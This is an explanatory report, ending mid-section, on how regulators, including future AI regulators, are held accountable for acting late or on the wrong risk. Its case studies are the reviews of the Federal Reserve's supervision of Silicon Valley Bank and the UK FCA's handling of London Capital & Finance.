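# Holding AI safety regulators accountable for late or misplaced intervention

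## What it means for a regulator to act too late or on the wrong thing

A regulator is a public body that oversees an activity, such as banking or the sale of medicines, and usually has the legal power to make people in that trade follow rules. Regulators can act after the harm has happened, or spend their effort on something that was never the problem. Governments have begun to create bodies to oversee artificial intelligence. AI institutes test and study advanced models but usually cannot order a company to do anything, while AI regulators can set or enforce legal duties. These bodies will sometimes act too late or on the wrong thing, and someone will have to examine what they did. Because AI oversight is only a few years old, most of the evidence on how to do that comes from older fields.

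### Late and misplaced intervention

An intervention is late if it comes after the overseer had, or should have had, enough information and power to act. Suppose a town's food inspector, who can close kitchens on the spot, receives a laboratory result on 1 March showing salmonella in a restaurant kitchen and closes the kitchen on 29 March. The response lag is the time from when an overseer had enough information to act to when it acted, here 28 days.

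Misplaced intervention targets the wrong risk, firm or activity, or uses the wrong measure. It may be too strict or irrelevant. A food inspector would make this mistake by spending March fining bakeries over the print size on their labels, or by closing every restaurant on a street because of a problem at one. Misplaced intervention often accompanies late intervention, since time spent on the bakeries may be why the inspector didn't close an unsafe restaurant sooner.

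Disputes about a response lag are nearly always about its starting date. The inspector may argue that a single result could have come from a spoiled sample, and that the information was good enough only when a second test came back on 20 March, which cuts the lag to nine days. An inspector who never took a sample has no lag at all on this count, although the kitchen is just as dangerous. The definition of late intervention therefore includes what the overseer *should* have known, a judgement that hindsight easily distorts. The lag can also start before anyone has broken a rule. *Basel Committee highlights best practice for early intervention*, an article in the trade publication Central Banking, reports that the committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, describes early intervention as action before a bank has "materially breached" regulations, so a supervisor who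 waits for the breach has already missed the time for it.

Proving that an intervention was misplaced requires some agreement on what the regulator was for, and the law does not always provide it. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee on the UK's roughly 90 regulators, found that some had so many duties, in no order of priority, that their job was not clear enough. The regulator of English universities, for example, had "a large degree of freedom in choosing what to focus on". A regulator with that much freedom can defend almost any choice. Not every witness saw this as a defect. Gareth Davies, the UK's chief public auditor, told the committee that regulation consists of balancing competing objectives. He may be right, but a reviewer still needs some ranking of the objectives before calling the balance wrong.

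### Four ways of being late

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Good Supervision*, Adrian, Moretti and colleagues (2023) attribute poor bank supervision to a lack of either the ability or the will to act. They draw on 60 assessments of national banking supervision that the Fund, often with the World Bank, completed between 2012 and June 2023. Their material covers four situations that an angry public tends to treat as the same.

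An overseer may miss the warning signs. Insufficient or low-quality data was a concern in nearly two thirds of the 60 assessments. Problems at small banks are especially easy to miss, because understaffed supervisors inspect these banks less often and rely on the figures the banks send in.

A regulator may see the warning signs and still not decide to act. The assessors found delayed action in a fifth of the cases, and Adrian and colleagues list many reasons for it, including fear of a lawsuit, a burden of proof that rests on the supervisor rather than the bank, political pressure, and too friendly a relationship with the industry. Some supervisors also worry that acting against a bank will itself frighten the markets. That fear does the most damage in the worst cases, because supervisors have more reason to fear intervening in a weaker bank.

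A regulator may decide to act and then act too weakly. Bank supervisors tend to begin with informal warnings, which often work and take little effort, but some keep issuing them long after a bank has stopped responding. American supervisors had spotted several of the weaknesses behind the bank failures of March 2023, but had largely left it to the banks to fix them. Weak action can also make a regulator's lag look shorter than it was. If the food inspector sends the restaurant a polite letter on 2 March, the file shows a response within a day, but the lag should be measured to the first step strong enough to address the danger. As a remedy, Adrian and colleagues favour a written ladder of measures, in which a harsher step becomes compulsory after a fixed period without improvement.

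A regulator may also lack the power to act. Some of the supervisors in the assessments could not revoke a licence, penalise an individual or demand more capital from a single risky bank. In other industries, the obstacle is the regulatory perimeter, the legal line between activities a regulator may control and those it may not.

A regulator is at fault if it had the power to act but did not look, did not decide or acted too weakly. If it lacked the power, the legislature is the one that acted too late, because supervisors, as Adrian and colleagues point out, cannot write their own laws and mandates. The distinction matters for fairness, and also for the remedy, because replacing an agency's head does not give the agency more legal power.

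The two kinds of fault are not always easy to separate. The Trades Union Congress told the Lords committee that the UK had 20 inspectors for about 40,000 employment agencies. If those inspectors miss an abuse, part of the blame belongs to whoever set their budget. Conversely, a regulator that knows of a gap in its powers and never tells the legislature has failed to do something it could easily have done.

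### What accountability requires

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean almost any virtue in government. Mark Bovens proposed a definition narrow enough to test in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

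In the example, the actor is the inspector and the forum might be the town council's health committee. The inspector must tell the committee what happened in March and why. The members question the account, perhaps asking why one test was not enough, and then reach a judgement. They might recommend dismissal or only say in public that the inspector was slow. Bovens includes informal consequences such as public embarrassment, and holds that the possibility of consequences matters even if the forum imposes none. If no consequences were possible, the inspector would only be volunteering information.

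The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Audit offices can usually expose mismanagement and suggest improvements but cannot enforce them. They depend on a parliament to press the minister, who presses the head of the agency. Any of these steps can fail, so a damning report does not prove that anything changed.

The definition excludes two related ideas, transparency and control. The inspector could post every test result online, and still nobody in particular would have the job of asking about them. A mayor who orders the inspector to visit a certain restaurant tomorrow is controlling the inspector, but no one has explained or justified anything. Accountability concerns past conduct, although Bovens adds that officials who expect questions later tend to adjust their conduct beforehand.

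It can be hard to establish who is responsible for a large agency's decisions because many officials contribute to them, a difficulty Bovens describes as the "problem of many hands". A forum can hold responsible the organisation as a unit, its head, every member, or each official in proportion to what he or she did. He thinks the last is the fairest, but courts and auditors often prefer to hold the organisation responsible because they then don't have to find out who did what. Delay is probably among the hardest failures to attribute to one person, since it consists largely of things that several people did not do.

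### The reviewers

An ex post review examines, after the event, what a regulator knew, decided and did. Several kinds of body conduct these reviews, some of them permanent. An inspector general is an official inside a US agency who audits and investigates it independently of its management and reports to the legislature. A national audit office examines public bodies from outside; the British one mainly assesses whether they give value for money. A super-regulator is a permanent body that assesses or supervises other regulators. In a parliamentary committee, elected or appointed legislators question a regulator's leaders, usually in public and sometimes on television.

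A government sets up a commissioned inquiry to investigate a single failure, appointing a judge or another outsider to lead it, and the inquiry ends with a report. Fellow regulators do the same work elsewhere, and in some systems they can correct or overrule the regulator. Courts decide whether the regulator broke the law and, in some countries, whether it must compensate the people it failed. Bovens calls legal accountability the most unambiguous type because judges work from detailed legal standards. Those standards also limit what a court can examine, and a regulator can be slow without breaking the law.

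Having many possible reviewers does not guarantee a review. The Lords committee concluded that parliamentary scrutiny of British regulators was "reactive and piecemeal", partly because legislators have little time and many regulators to watch. It proposed a statutory body, an Office for Regulatory Performance, to scrutinise regulators regularly on Parliament's behalf. It also cited a method that worked after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Commons Treasury Committee placed its own specialist advisers inside the financial regulator to examine the regulator's reports on failed banks.

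### Independence and its price

Legislatures deliberately keep many regulators at a distance from ministers. Stuart Hudson, a former official at two British regulators, told the Lords committee that this is "unusual" in a democracy and that the reasons for it are long-term stability and protection against companies that lobby ministers. Regulators also need distance from those companies, or they begin to see the industry's interest as their own.

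Evidence from banking favours independence. Adrian and colleagues report that insufficient independence was the most common institutional weakness in the 60 assessments, and that banks tended to be less fragile in countries that came closer to meeting the international standards for setting up a supervisor. Those standards also cover legal powers, resources and accountability, so the finding cannot isolate the effect of independence.

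No regulator is wholly independent of government, since ministers often choose its board, give it guidance and in some cases set its budget. Voters have less influence because, as one witness told the Lords committee, they "can't vote out bad regulators". Reviews of what regulators have done therefore have to provide some of the accountability that elections provide for politicians.

Such a review can strengthen a regulator's independence. An agency that has satisfied an outside examiner can answer a minister who calls it incompetent, and the examiner may find that the delay began with a budget cut or a call from the ministry. Review can also weaken independence. Adrian and colleagues warn against mistaking accountability for advance interference by government departments, particularly those whose main interest is cutting costs. Fear of punishment can weaken independence too, because officials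 who expect punishment only for acting too late will act on too much, and those who expect it only for acting wrongly will wait. Many countries therefore grant regulators statutory immunity, which protects them by law from suits for damages over how they did their jobs. Immunity lets supervisors be firm, but it also removes one way for people they harm to hold them to account.

American law on this question changed on 29 June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute let the president remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 President Trump fired two of them without alleging any of these, telling them that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. The Court struck down the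 protection by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that officers who wield the president's power stay accountable to the president only if the president can remove them at will. It also doubted that insulating agencies from the president had ever produced neutral expertise, and thought it often just made them more obedient to Congress. The dissenters replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

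The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), expects members of dozens of commissions to lose their protection from being fired without cause, though the Supreme Court kept it for the governors of the Federal Reserve. If Congress created a commission to enforce rules on AI developers, its members would probably lack this protection too.

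The ruling adds less than it seems to in cases of late intervention. "Neglect of duty" was already a ground for removal, and it would arguably have covered a commissioner who failed to act on a known danger. The president can now also dismiss a commissioner who acted promptly and on the right thing. In Bovens's terms, this power is closer to control than to accountability, because the president can use it without first hearing the commissioner's explanation, asking questions or judging the commissioner's conduct.

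Much therefore depends on four details of how a review works. The first is whether it began because of a legal trigger, meaning an event or threshold that obliges or allows someone to start a review, or because a minister chose to start one after a scandal. The second is who the reviewers were and whether they owed anything to the regulator or the government. The third is what they could see, which can range from confidential files and staff interviews to published documents only. The fourth is what consequences the review had for the regulator, its officials and the law.

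## Silicon Valley Bank: a review the law requires after a large loss

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits in US banks up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, using a fund that the banks pay into. If a bank's failure costs the fund more than $50 million, the law requires the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank to conduct a material loss review, whether or not anyone in government wants one. The inspector general must determine why the loss was so large, examine the agency's supervision of the bank, and recommend any changes that seem necessary.

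Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. By May the FDIC put the cost to its fund at about $16.1 billion, more than 300 times the threshold for a required review. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had supervised SVB together with California's state regulator, so the Federal Reserve's inspector general had to conduct the review. Three other reviews have covered the failure, and one is still running. All four describe supervisors as too slow, but they give different reasons, and politicians and officials have fought over which reviewers to trust.

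### A rule from 1991

Congress wrote the rule into the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991. During the 1980s, regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions and banks stay open, hoping they would recover, and the delay increased the eventual losses. The act added section 38 to the older law on deposit insurance. This section specifies when supervisors must act against a weak bank and requires inspectors general to review the supervisors' work when a failure is still expensive.

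The original threshold was $25 million or 2 per cent of the failed bank's assets, whichever was larger. After the 2008 financial crisis, that threshold required more reviews than the inspectors general could easily handle, since 157 banks failed in 2010 alone. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, raised it to $200 million for losses in 2010 and 2011, then lowered it to $150 million for the next two years and to $50 million from 2014. For a smaller loss, the inspector general only has to check whether something unusual justifies a full review.

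The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) records the steps in this case. On 26 March 2023 the FDIC estimated the loss at about $20 billion, which it later cut to $16.1 billion. On 12 May the FDIC's inspector general formally notified its counterpart at the Federal Reserve. The law allows six months for the report, which came out after four and a half, on 25 September. Because the law required the review, no politician or Federal Reserve official had to decide that the supervisors deserved scrutiny.

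However, a loss to the fund is only a rough sign of bad supervision, and a supervisor who makes serious mistakes can escape the compulsory review through luck. Silvergate Bank, another Californian bank supervised by the Federal Reserve, announced on 8 March 2023 that it would liquidate itself. It repaid its depositors at no cost to the fund, so the law did not require a review, but the inspector general chose to examine the bank's supervision.

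### Why the automatic rule for supervisors did not apply

The other half of section 38, prompt corrective action, should make such reviews rare. It sorts banks into five classes by their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the fund do. One measure is the leverage ratio, capital divided by total assets. A bank at 5 per cent or more is well capitalised, and a bank between 4 and 5 per cent is adequately capitalised. Below 4 per cent, the bank must file a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and the supervisor must restrict its growth. Below 3 per cent, the supervisor must go further, for instance by making the bank sell shares, merge or replace its managers. If the bank's tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, the supervisor must generally put it into receivership within 90 days. This is a compulsory version of the written ladder of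 measures that Adrian and colleagues recommend to bank supervisors.

SVB never came close to triggering prompt corrective action. Its leverage ratio was about 8 per cent at the end of 2022 because of how banks count losses on bonds. SVB had put a large part of its customers' deposits into long-dated government and mortgage bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rise, older bonds that pay less lose market value. But a bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures may go on recording it at roughly what it paid, since it should eventually get the face value back. SVB's unrealised losses on the bonds it had classed this way rose from $1.3 billion at the end of 2021 to $15.2 billion a year later, when its entire equity was $15.5 billion. The rules for banks of its size also let it leave out of its regulatory capital another $2.5 billion of losses on bonds that it was willing to sell.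 So neither set of losses lowered the leverage ratio, on which prompt corrective action depends.

In October 2022 the Federal Reserve told SVB's parent company that its capital broadly met expectations. In February 2023 Federal Reserve staff told the governors that SVB's unrealised losses had reached 110 per cent of its capital in the third quarter of 2022. Yet the bank's capital rating was still satisfactory when it failed.

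A trigger based on market values would have caught SVB during 2022, but it would also have caught banks whose depositors were unlikely to leave, and which could therefore wait for their bonds to mature. SVB was in danger because it had both the losses and depositors who could leave in a day, with about 94 per cent of deposits above the insurance limit. Section 38 lets a supervisor treat a bank as one class lower if it engages in unsafe practices, but this only moves a bank in the top class down to the second, where the law requires very little. In its own review of March 2024, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, asked Congress to consider triggers other than capital, so that unsafe practices would force supervisors to act before losses reduced the bank's capital.

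### How the Federal Reserve supervised the bank

The Federal Reserve's Board in Washington delegates daily supervision to regional Reserve Banks, in SVB's case the one in San Francisco, and keeps a say in larger decisions. Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5, both overall and on six components that include management, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also issue findings, which are formal demands that the bank fix a problem. The Federal Reserve OIG, whose reviewers could read the internal files and interview the staff, wrote the fullest account of how examiners supervised SVB.

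At the end of 2017 SVB had about $50 billion in assets, which was then the threshold between the section for regional banks and the section for large ones, where the standards were stricter and the teams bigger. San Francisco's examiners had begun to discuss moving SVB to the large-bank section. In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks, the Board raised the threshold to $100 billion, and SVB stayed in the regional section.

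SVB then doubled in size twice, passing $100 billion in assets in 2020 and $200 billion in 2021. Over the same period, the regional section's annual hours on the bank fell to about 7,900 in 2019 and 6,900 in 2020. Those hours still exceeded the recommendation from the Federal Reserve's planning model, which was designed for banks with less than $10 billion. The recommendation for both years was 50 hours on liquidity and thousands on credit. One interviewee called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". When the pandemic came, the Federal Reserve classed SVB as low-risk because its customers were not hotels or restaurants, and cancelled five examinations.

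The examiners still noticed several problems. Their March 2019 report warned that SVB depended on venture capital and private equity firms, whose deposits moved in large and irregular amounts. They issued a finding on how the bank managed this risk, but gave the bank the best liquidity rating because it had plenty of cash. They repeated that rating in 2020 and 2021. In February 2021, after a poor technology examination, the San Francisco team planned a formal agreement with the bank and considered lowering its management rating. Officials in Washington and San Francisco discussed this with the state regulator and decided to monitor the bank instead.

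SVB joined the large-bank section in June 2021, six months after its assets first passed $100 billion, because the rule uses a four-quarter average. The San Francisco Fed had asked for 12 more examiners in March. The Board approved six for 2021 and six for 2022, and the team was not complete until August 2022. By then SVB's assets had grown from about $161 billion to $211 billion.

Examiners reviewing liquidity in August 2021 found basic weaknesses in how the bank prepared for withdrawals. That autumn the San Francisco Fed proposed a lower liquidity rating. The supervisors delayed the year's ratings by six months, partly because the regional section had rated the bank well only four months earlier and they felt they needed more evidence to contradict that rating.

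Interest rates began to rise in March 2022. SVB bet that they would soon fall and removed its hedges against rising rates. In June the Board's surveillance team listed SVB's parent company among those with the highest unrealised losses and put it on a watch list. The first downgrade came on 17 August 2022, when the overall and management ratings went from 2 to 3 and the liquidity rating from 1 to 2. In the letter announcing the downgrade, the examiners still counted the bank's large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds as something that reduced its risk. In November they told SVB that its interest-rate models were unreliable and agreed internally to lower its market-risk rating, but postponed the downgrade to early 2023. They scheduled a proper review of its interest-rate risk for May 2023.

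On 8 March 2023 SVB's parent company announced that SVB had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and that it planned to raise $2 billion. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. They requested another $100 billion for 10 March, and California's regulator closed the bank. Blockworks reported from the Federal Reserve's review that SVB then had 31 open supervisory findings, compared with about ten at other banks. Its overall rating was still 3, which is defined to mean that a bank is unlikely to fail.

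The length of the response lag depends on the starting date and on which action counts as a response. According to the most recent of the four reviews, supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. The August downgrade came five months later, but it concerned management and did nothing about the bonds. If only a step strong enough to address the main danger counts, the lag lasted a full year and had not ended when the bank failed.

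Part of the intervention was also misplaced. The large-bank section spent 24,719 hours on SVB in 2022, more than three times what the regional section spent in 2019, so by then a lack of time explains little. It spent those hours largely on the bank's committees, internal audit and risk procedures. The team proposed an in-depth review of interest-rate risk but gave priority to governance problems. Throughout, the San Francisco examiners met the Federal Reserve's requirement on how often to examine the bank.

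### The inspector general's findings and recommendations

The Federal Reserve OIG blamed SVB's directors and managers for the bank's failure and made three findings about its supervisors. The regional section did not adapt its approach as SVB grew and became more complex. The Board and the San Francisco Fed handled the bank's move to the large-bank section badly. They provided no guidance, held no joint examinations beforehand and put the new team in place late. The large-bank examiners should have looked closely at how rising interest rates were affecting SVB's bonds.

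Three of the seven recommendations concern the regional section. They are for the Federal Reserve to reconsider the section's approach to large or fast-growing banks and train its staff accordingly, to check whether the planning model suits such banks, and to plan examinations around the most pressing risks. The fourth is to write guidance on moving a bank between sections, with a timetable for forming the new team. The last three are for the Federal Reserve to make examiners use the surveillance team's warnings, to improve planning in the large-bank section, and to have its examiners weigh a bank's finances as well as its procedures.

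The Board accepted all seven recommendations and promised to finish the work by 31 December 2024. The inspector general promised to follow up but cannot force the Board to act. Much of the structure the recommendations were meant to improve has since changed. Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, has cut the supervision division by about 30 per cent, according to Once (2026), in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*. The promised training and guidance for examiners will achieve less if many of them leave.

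The report had no personal consequences, and the inspector general did not design it to have any. It states that it serves no investigatory purpose, and it identifies people only as "a Board official" or "a Reserve Bank interviewee". So many officials were involved in each postponement that the case illustrates Bovens's problem of many hands. The inspector general addressed all seven recommendations to the head of the supervision division. None concerns the higher thresholds of 2018 and 2019, although the inspector general counted them among the reasons supervision had lagged.

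A separate note dealt with SVB's chief executive, who sat on the board of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, which supervised SVB. Such directors may not see confidential supervisory information, and the reviewers heard no evidence that he had influenced anything. But officials had considered removing him as SVB's ratings fell, and kept him on because his departure might have signaled to the market that SVB was in trouble. The inspector general raised how this looked as a matter for management to consider.

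### Three other reviews

The Federal Reserve's own review appeared first, on 28 April 2023, seven weeks after the failure. Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, oversaw it and released confidential material with it. He wrote that supervision "did not work with sufficient force and urgency". The review's chapter on the main risks, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG is the parent company), concluded that neither the bank's practices nor its supervisors had kept pace with the bank's growth.

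The GAO published its report, *Bank Supervision: More Timely Escalation of Supervisory Action Needed*, on 6 March 2024. Besides asking for new triggers, the GAO recommended that the Federal Reserve give examiners clearer criteria for when to move from findings to stronger measures.

In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Bowman had commissioned a further review. She confirmed it in a television interview in March and blamed both the supervisors and the bank's managers for the failure (Schroeder 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, Reuters). The Federal Reserve hired Starling Trust Sciences, a consulting firm also called Starling Advisory Group, to carry out the review, and the firm plans four reports.

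Bowman presented the initial findings in London on 18 September 2026. According to Once, Starling found a "long-standing culture of risk aversion", in which examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to act and be wrong, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide. In response, the Federal Reserve told examination teams to send its supervision leaders a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. That measure at least addresses the problem, because examiners' doubts now go to someone who can settle them. But the initial findings were largely an assessment of the three earlier reviews, as Campbell (2026) noted in the trade paper American Banker (*SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*).

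The second report followed on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) summarises testimony in which Bowman said Starling had found that supervisors took substantial action but did not fix the bank's weaknesses. Starling blamed the split of authority and responsibility between the Board and the Reserve Banks. It also asked the four people who had served as vice chair for supervision or performed its functions what powers the job carries. Three described an executive post and one described a federated arrangement, a disagreement that makes it hard for a bank's examiners to know whose decision to wait for.

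According to the September account, the examiners knew and did not act. The November account is less critical of them, and the inspector general's chronology fits it better, since supervisors examined the bank constantly and issued repeated demands. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026) reports that Starling found none of this activity dealt with the central problem of interest-rate risk, and that the difficulties were not tied to particular officials or policies. The final report is due in early 2027, with independent experts' assessments and policy recommendations to follow.

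| Review | Published | Whom the reviewers answer to | On the loosening of rules in 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve staff under Barr | April 2023 | The vice chair for supervision | A cause, together with a softer approach to supervision |
| Federal Reserve OIG | September 2023 | The Board and Congress | One of four reasons why regional supervision lagged |
| GAO | March 2024 | Congress | Not singled out |
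| Starling | September and November 2026, final report due in 2027 | The Federal Reserve, as its client | Not a cause of the delays |

The reviewers also treat the bank run differently. In the inspector general's account, customers speculated on social media about whether SVB was solvent. An article in The American Prospect (2026), a left-leaning magazine, accuses venture capitalists of stoking the panic there. Starling commissioned an analysis from the consultancy Charles River Associates, which found that 96 per cent of the social media activity about the run came after the failure was inevitable. If that is right, supervisors cannot use the excuse that a new kind of run took them by surprise.

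### Was the loosening of the rules a cause?

The 2018 law raised the size at which tougher standards automatically apply from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Board decide whether to apply them to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Board's "tailoring rule" of October 2019 set the standards for each size of bank. Randal Quarles, then vice chair for supervision, designed the rule, and Bowman voted for it as a governor.

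In his review, Barr blamed both the rule and a change of attitude. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, from the banking blog bankregblog, quotes his view that a shift in policy "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards". In a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal quote a related passage, which reports that staff felt "a need to accumulate more evidence than in the past". Barr's reviewers also calculated that under the older liquidity rule SVB would have fallen about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023. That calculation has a weakness, because a bank can meet the requirement largely with the kind of government-backed bonds that SVB already held.

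The inspector general's evidence on the earlier years is harder to dismiss. In 2017 SVB was close to the old $50 billion threshold for stricter supervision, and preparations for it stopped when the law changed. The bank then grew until 2021 under the regional section, which treated a $95 billion bank much like a $10 billion one. A Board official told the reviewers that the Board had understood the law as a message to reduce the burden on banks. Even when SVB was clearly going to move to the large-bank section, staff hesitated to prepare it because they did not want to seem to apply the stricter standards early. But the report also gives three other reasons the regional section fell behind: too few examiner hours, too little experience with large banks, and the pandemic pause.

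Bowman, summarising Starling's work, rejected the charge: "The delays in supervisory action were not caused by the regulatory tailoring mandate." She added that Quarles had stepped down in October 2021, before SVB's problems were most apparent. By March 2022 SVB had been in the large-bank section for nine months, so the 2018 law did not stop anyone from acting. As bankregblog points out, reviews after the 2008 crisis had already found supervisors who deferred to banks and delayed acting, which also supports the idea of an older culture.

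Much of this dispute arises because the inspector general and Bowman were answering different questions. The inspector general was explaining why SVB entered the large-bank section in 2021 with overly favorable ratings and no preparation, and the change of rules clearly matters to that question. Bowman was explaining why supervisors who could see the trouble in 2022 did not stop it. She also cleared only the "mandate", which Congress imposed, while Barr mainly criticized how the Board carried it out and the tone its leaders set. Quarles's departure does not settle the dispute either, because his rules stayed in force and habits persist after the person who encouraged them leaves.

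Barr's reviewers and Starling disagree mainly over why supervisors wanted six more months of evidence in late 2021. The reviewers would trace this to the policies of the preceding years, and Starling to a much older fear of being wrong. Comparing how quickly examiners acted on similar problems before and after 2018 would help to separate the two explanations. Judging by what is public so far, the loosening of the rules contributed to the failure of supervision but cannot by itself explain why supervisors did not act in 2022.

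### Who may review the Federal Reserve

Each reviewer has drawn objections. Barr's team was reviewing its own organisation in a hurry. In June 2023, Bowman complained that the report was the work of one board member and that the others had not reviewed it before publication (Central Banking, *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*). The law firm Davis Polk also called it a self-assessment by supervisory staff under extreme time pressure, and thought the inspector general's report was more independent and better considered.

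The inspector general's independence is also limited, because the chair of the Federal Reserve Board makes the appointment. At many large agencies, the president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. Days after SVB failed, Warren, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican senator, proposed a bill to require the same at the Federal Reserve. The GAO is more independent of the Federal Reserve because it works for Congress. It may audit how the Federal Reserve supervises banks, but the law bars it from auditing monetary policy.

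Bowman wanted an independent third party to conduct a review. The ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported her argument that an outsider who relies on published material is at a disadvantage without the full supervisory record or the means to interview staff at length. That is a fair argument for giving an outside reviewer access, but it was a weaker reason for another review, because the inspector general had just published a report based on internal files and interviews. The Federal Reserve explained its decision in its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. It compared the new effort only with the internal review, which it described as hurried and limited in scope, and did not mention the inspector general or the GAO.

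The senators objected to Starling from the start. On 18 February 2026 Warren, Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders asked Bowman for documents about the contract, in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee website. By 3 June they had received no answer, and Warren and Blumenthal wrote again to ask Bowman to end the review. They had learned that Quarles chaired a Starling report on bank supervision published in April 2026. He had also written an opening letter for the firm, given it an interview and appeared at its events. The senators argued that a firm with these ties, working for an official who had voted for the 2019 rule, was very unlikely to blame the rule. They conceded that Quarles's role in the review, if any, was unclear. The American Prospect reported that Bowman had also written for a series of Starling reports in 2024.

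On 14 July Warren asked Michael Horowitz, the Federal Reserve's inspector general, to investigate whether hiring Starling had broken any rules on procurement or conflicts of interest, and whether a fourth review amounted to waste (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Her letter cited press reports that Starling had sought two extensions, had struggled to speak to former officials and obtain documents, and wanted the Federal Reserve to help with its legal costs if Congress questioned it. As of early December 2026 Horowitz does not appear to have answered publicly. An investigation would put him in a strange position, since his office wrote one of the reports that Starling is reassessing.

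Starling's founder, Stephen Scott, had already responded to doubts about the firm. "Our focus is on facts, not politics, and on problems, not people," he said in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. Some of SVB's former independent directors had spoken to him, but several former Federal Reserve employees had declined. When Bowman presented the first findings in September, she responded that the review "is not about assigning blame". Warren accused Bowman of wasting public money on people who appeared to be "her partisan friends", and dismissed the report as an attempt to rewrite history.

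Starling's conclusions may still be right, and its finding about examiners who feared being wrong closely matches what the inspector general documented about the ratings that supervisors postponed in 2021. But outsiders had little chance to check the conclusions in September, because the Federal Reserve did not release the full report with the speech, and Starling's co-founder Erich Hoefer said the firm could not share it without its client's authorisation. In October Warren wrote again, according to Law360's *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*, to ask who had let some outside experts see a report early and how the Federal Reserve had chosen them. The inspector general, by contrast, had published a 53-page report with the Board's response attached, so a reader who distrusts the inspector general can at least test the report's conclusions against the dates.

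## London Capital and Finance: a judge's investigation of the UK financial regulator

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms in the UK treat their customers. It had authorised London Capital & Finance (LCF), which sold bonds to the public and said it would lend the money to small and medium-sized businesses. LCF collapsed on 30 January 2019, when its directors appointed administrators, who run an insolvent company for its creditors. It had raised about £237 million from 11,625 bondholders. A year later the administrators warned that the firm's assets might return as little as 25 per cent of that sum, a loss of about £178 million.

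Unlike at SVB, the regulator's attention was misplaced at LCF for a legal reason. Issuing the kind of bonds LCF sold was not a regulated activity, so the bonds fell outside the regulatory perimeter. FCA staff dealt with the small part of the business they had a clear duty to regulate, and for more than two years they discounted warnings about the rest.

The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, ordered an investigation, and the FCA appointed Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former Court of Appeal judge, to lead it. Gloster (2020), in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation*, concluded that the FCA had not supervised LCF in a way that let the regulator meet its legal objectives.

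### An authorised firm with an unregulated business

The FCA took over regulation of LCF and about 50,000 other consumer credit firms from another agency in April 2014. In June 2016 it gave LCF permission to arrange loans. In October LCF applied for further permissions connected with investments. The business plan it enclosed showed actual revenue of £0 from regulated business in 2015 and 2016. The FCA approved the application on 13 June 2017.

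Authorisation was valuable to LCF because it impressed investors. FCA executives called this the "halo" effect, in which a firm's regulated status makes its unregulated products look safe. Many bondholders told Gloster that they would not have invested if LCF had been unauthorised. From November 2017 LCF also sold its bonds as tax-free savings accounts, and sales rose sharply. The bonds did not qualify for this tax treatment, but neither the FCA nor the tax authority checked, because of a gap between their responsibilities.

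The FCA could act on LCF's business even outside the regulatory perimeter. Its advertising rules applied to LCF's advertisements, including those for unregulated bonds. As an authorised firm, LCF also had to be "fit and proper", a test that covers the whole firm and includes the risk that criminals might use it. The FCA could have demanded documents, restricted LCF's permissions or banned its advertisements.

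Between January 2016 and August 2017, the team that checks financial promotions wrote to LCF or its associates on six dates. In the first letter it objected to the words "Protection 100%" on LCF's website. LCF replaced them with "Assets secured", and after one more change the team closed the file. In August 2017 the team threatened to make a senior person at LCF certify that the firm had proper controls over its advertising. LCF changed its website again, and the team closed that file too. Staff treated each breach as a separate wording problem, and no breach led them to examine the business behind the advertisements.

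Senior managers had understood the danger for years. A November 2012 paper for executives at the FCA's predecessor described the halo risk, and the FCA's executive committee agreed principles for handling it in January 2013. By April, the FCA's internal auditors had found that no one had made progress on them. In July 2016, another paper for the committee named two earlier cases in which the misconduct was mainly in unregulated business but the public expected the FCA to act. One was Connaught, a group of investment funds. Little of this reached the staff who handled LCF.

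### What happened to the warnings

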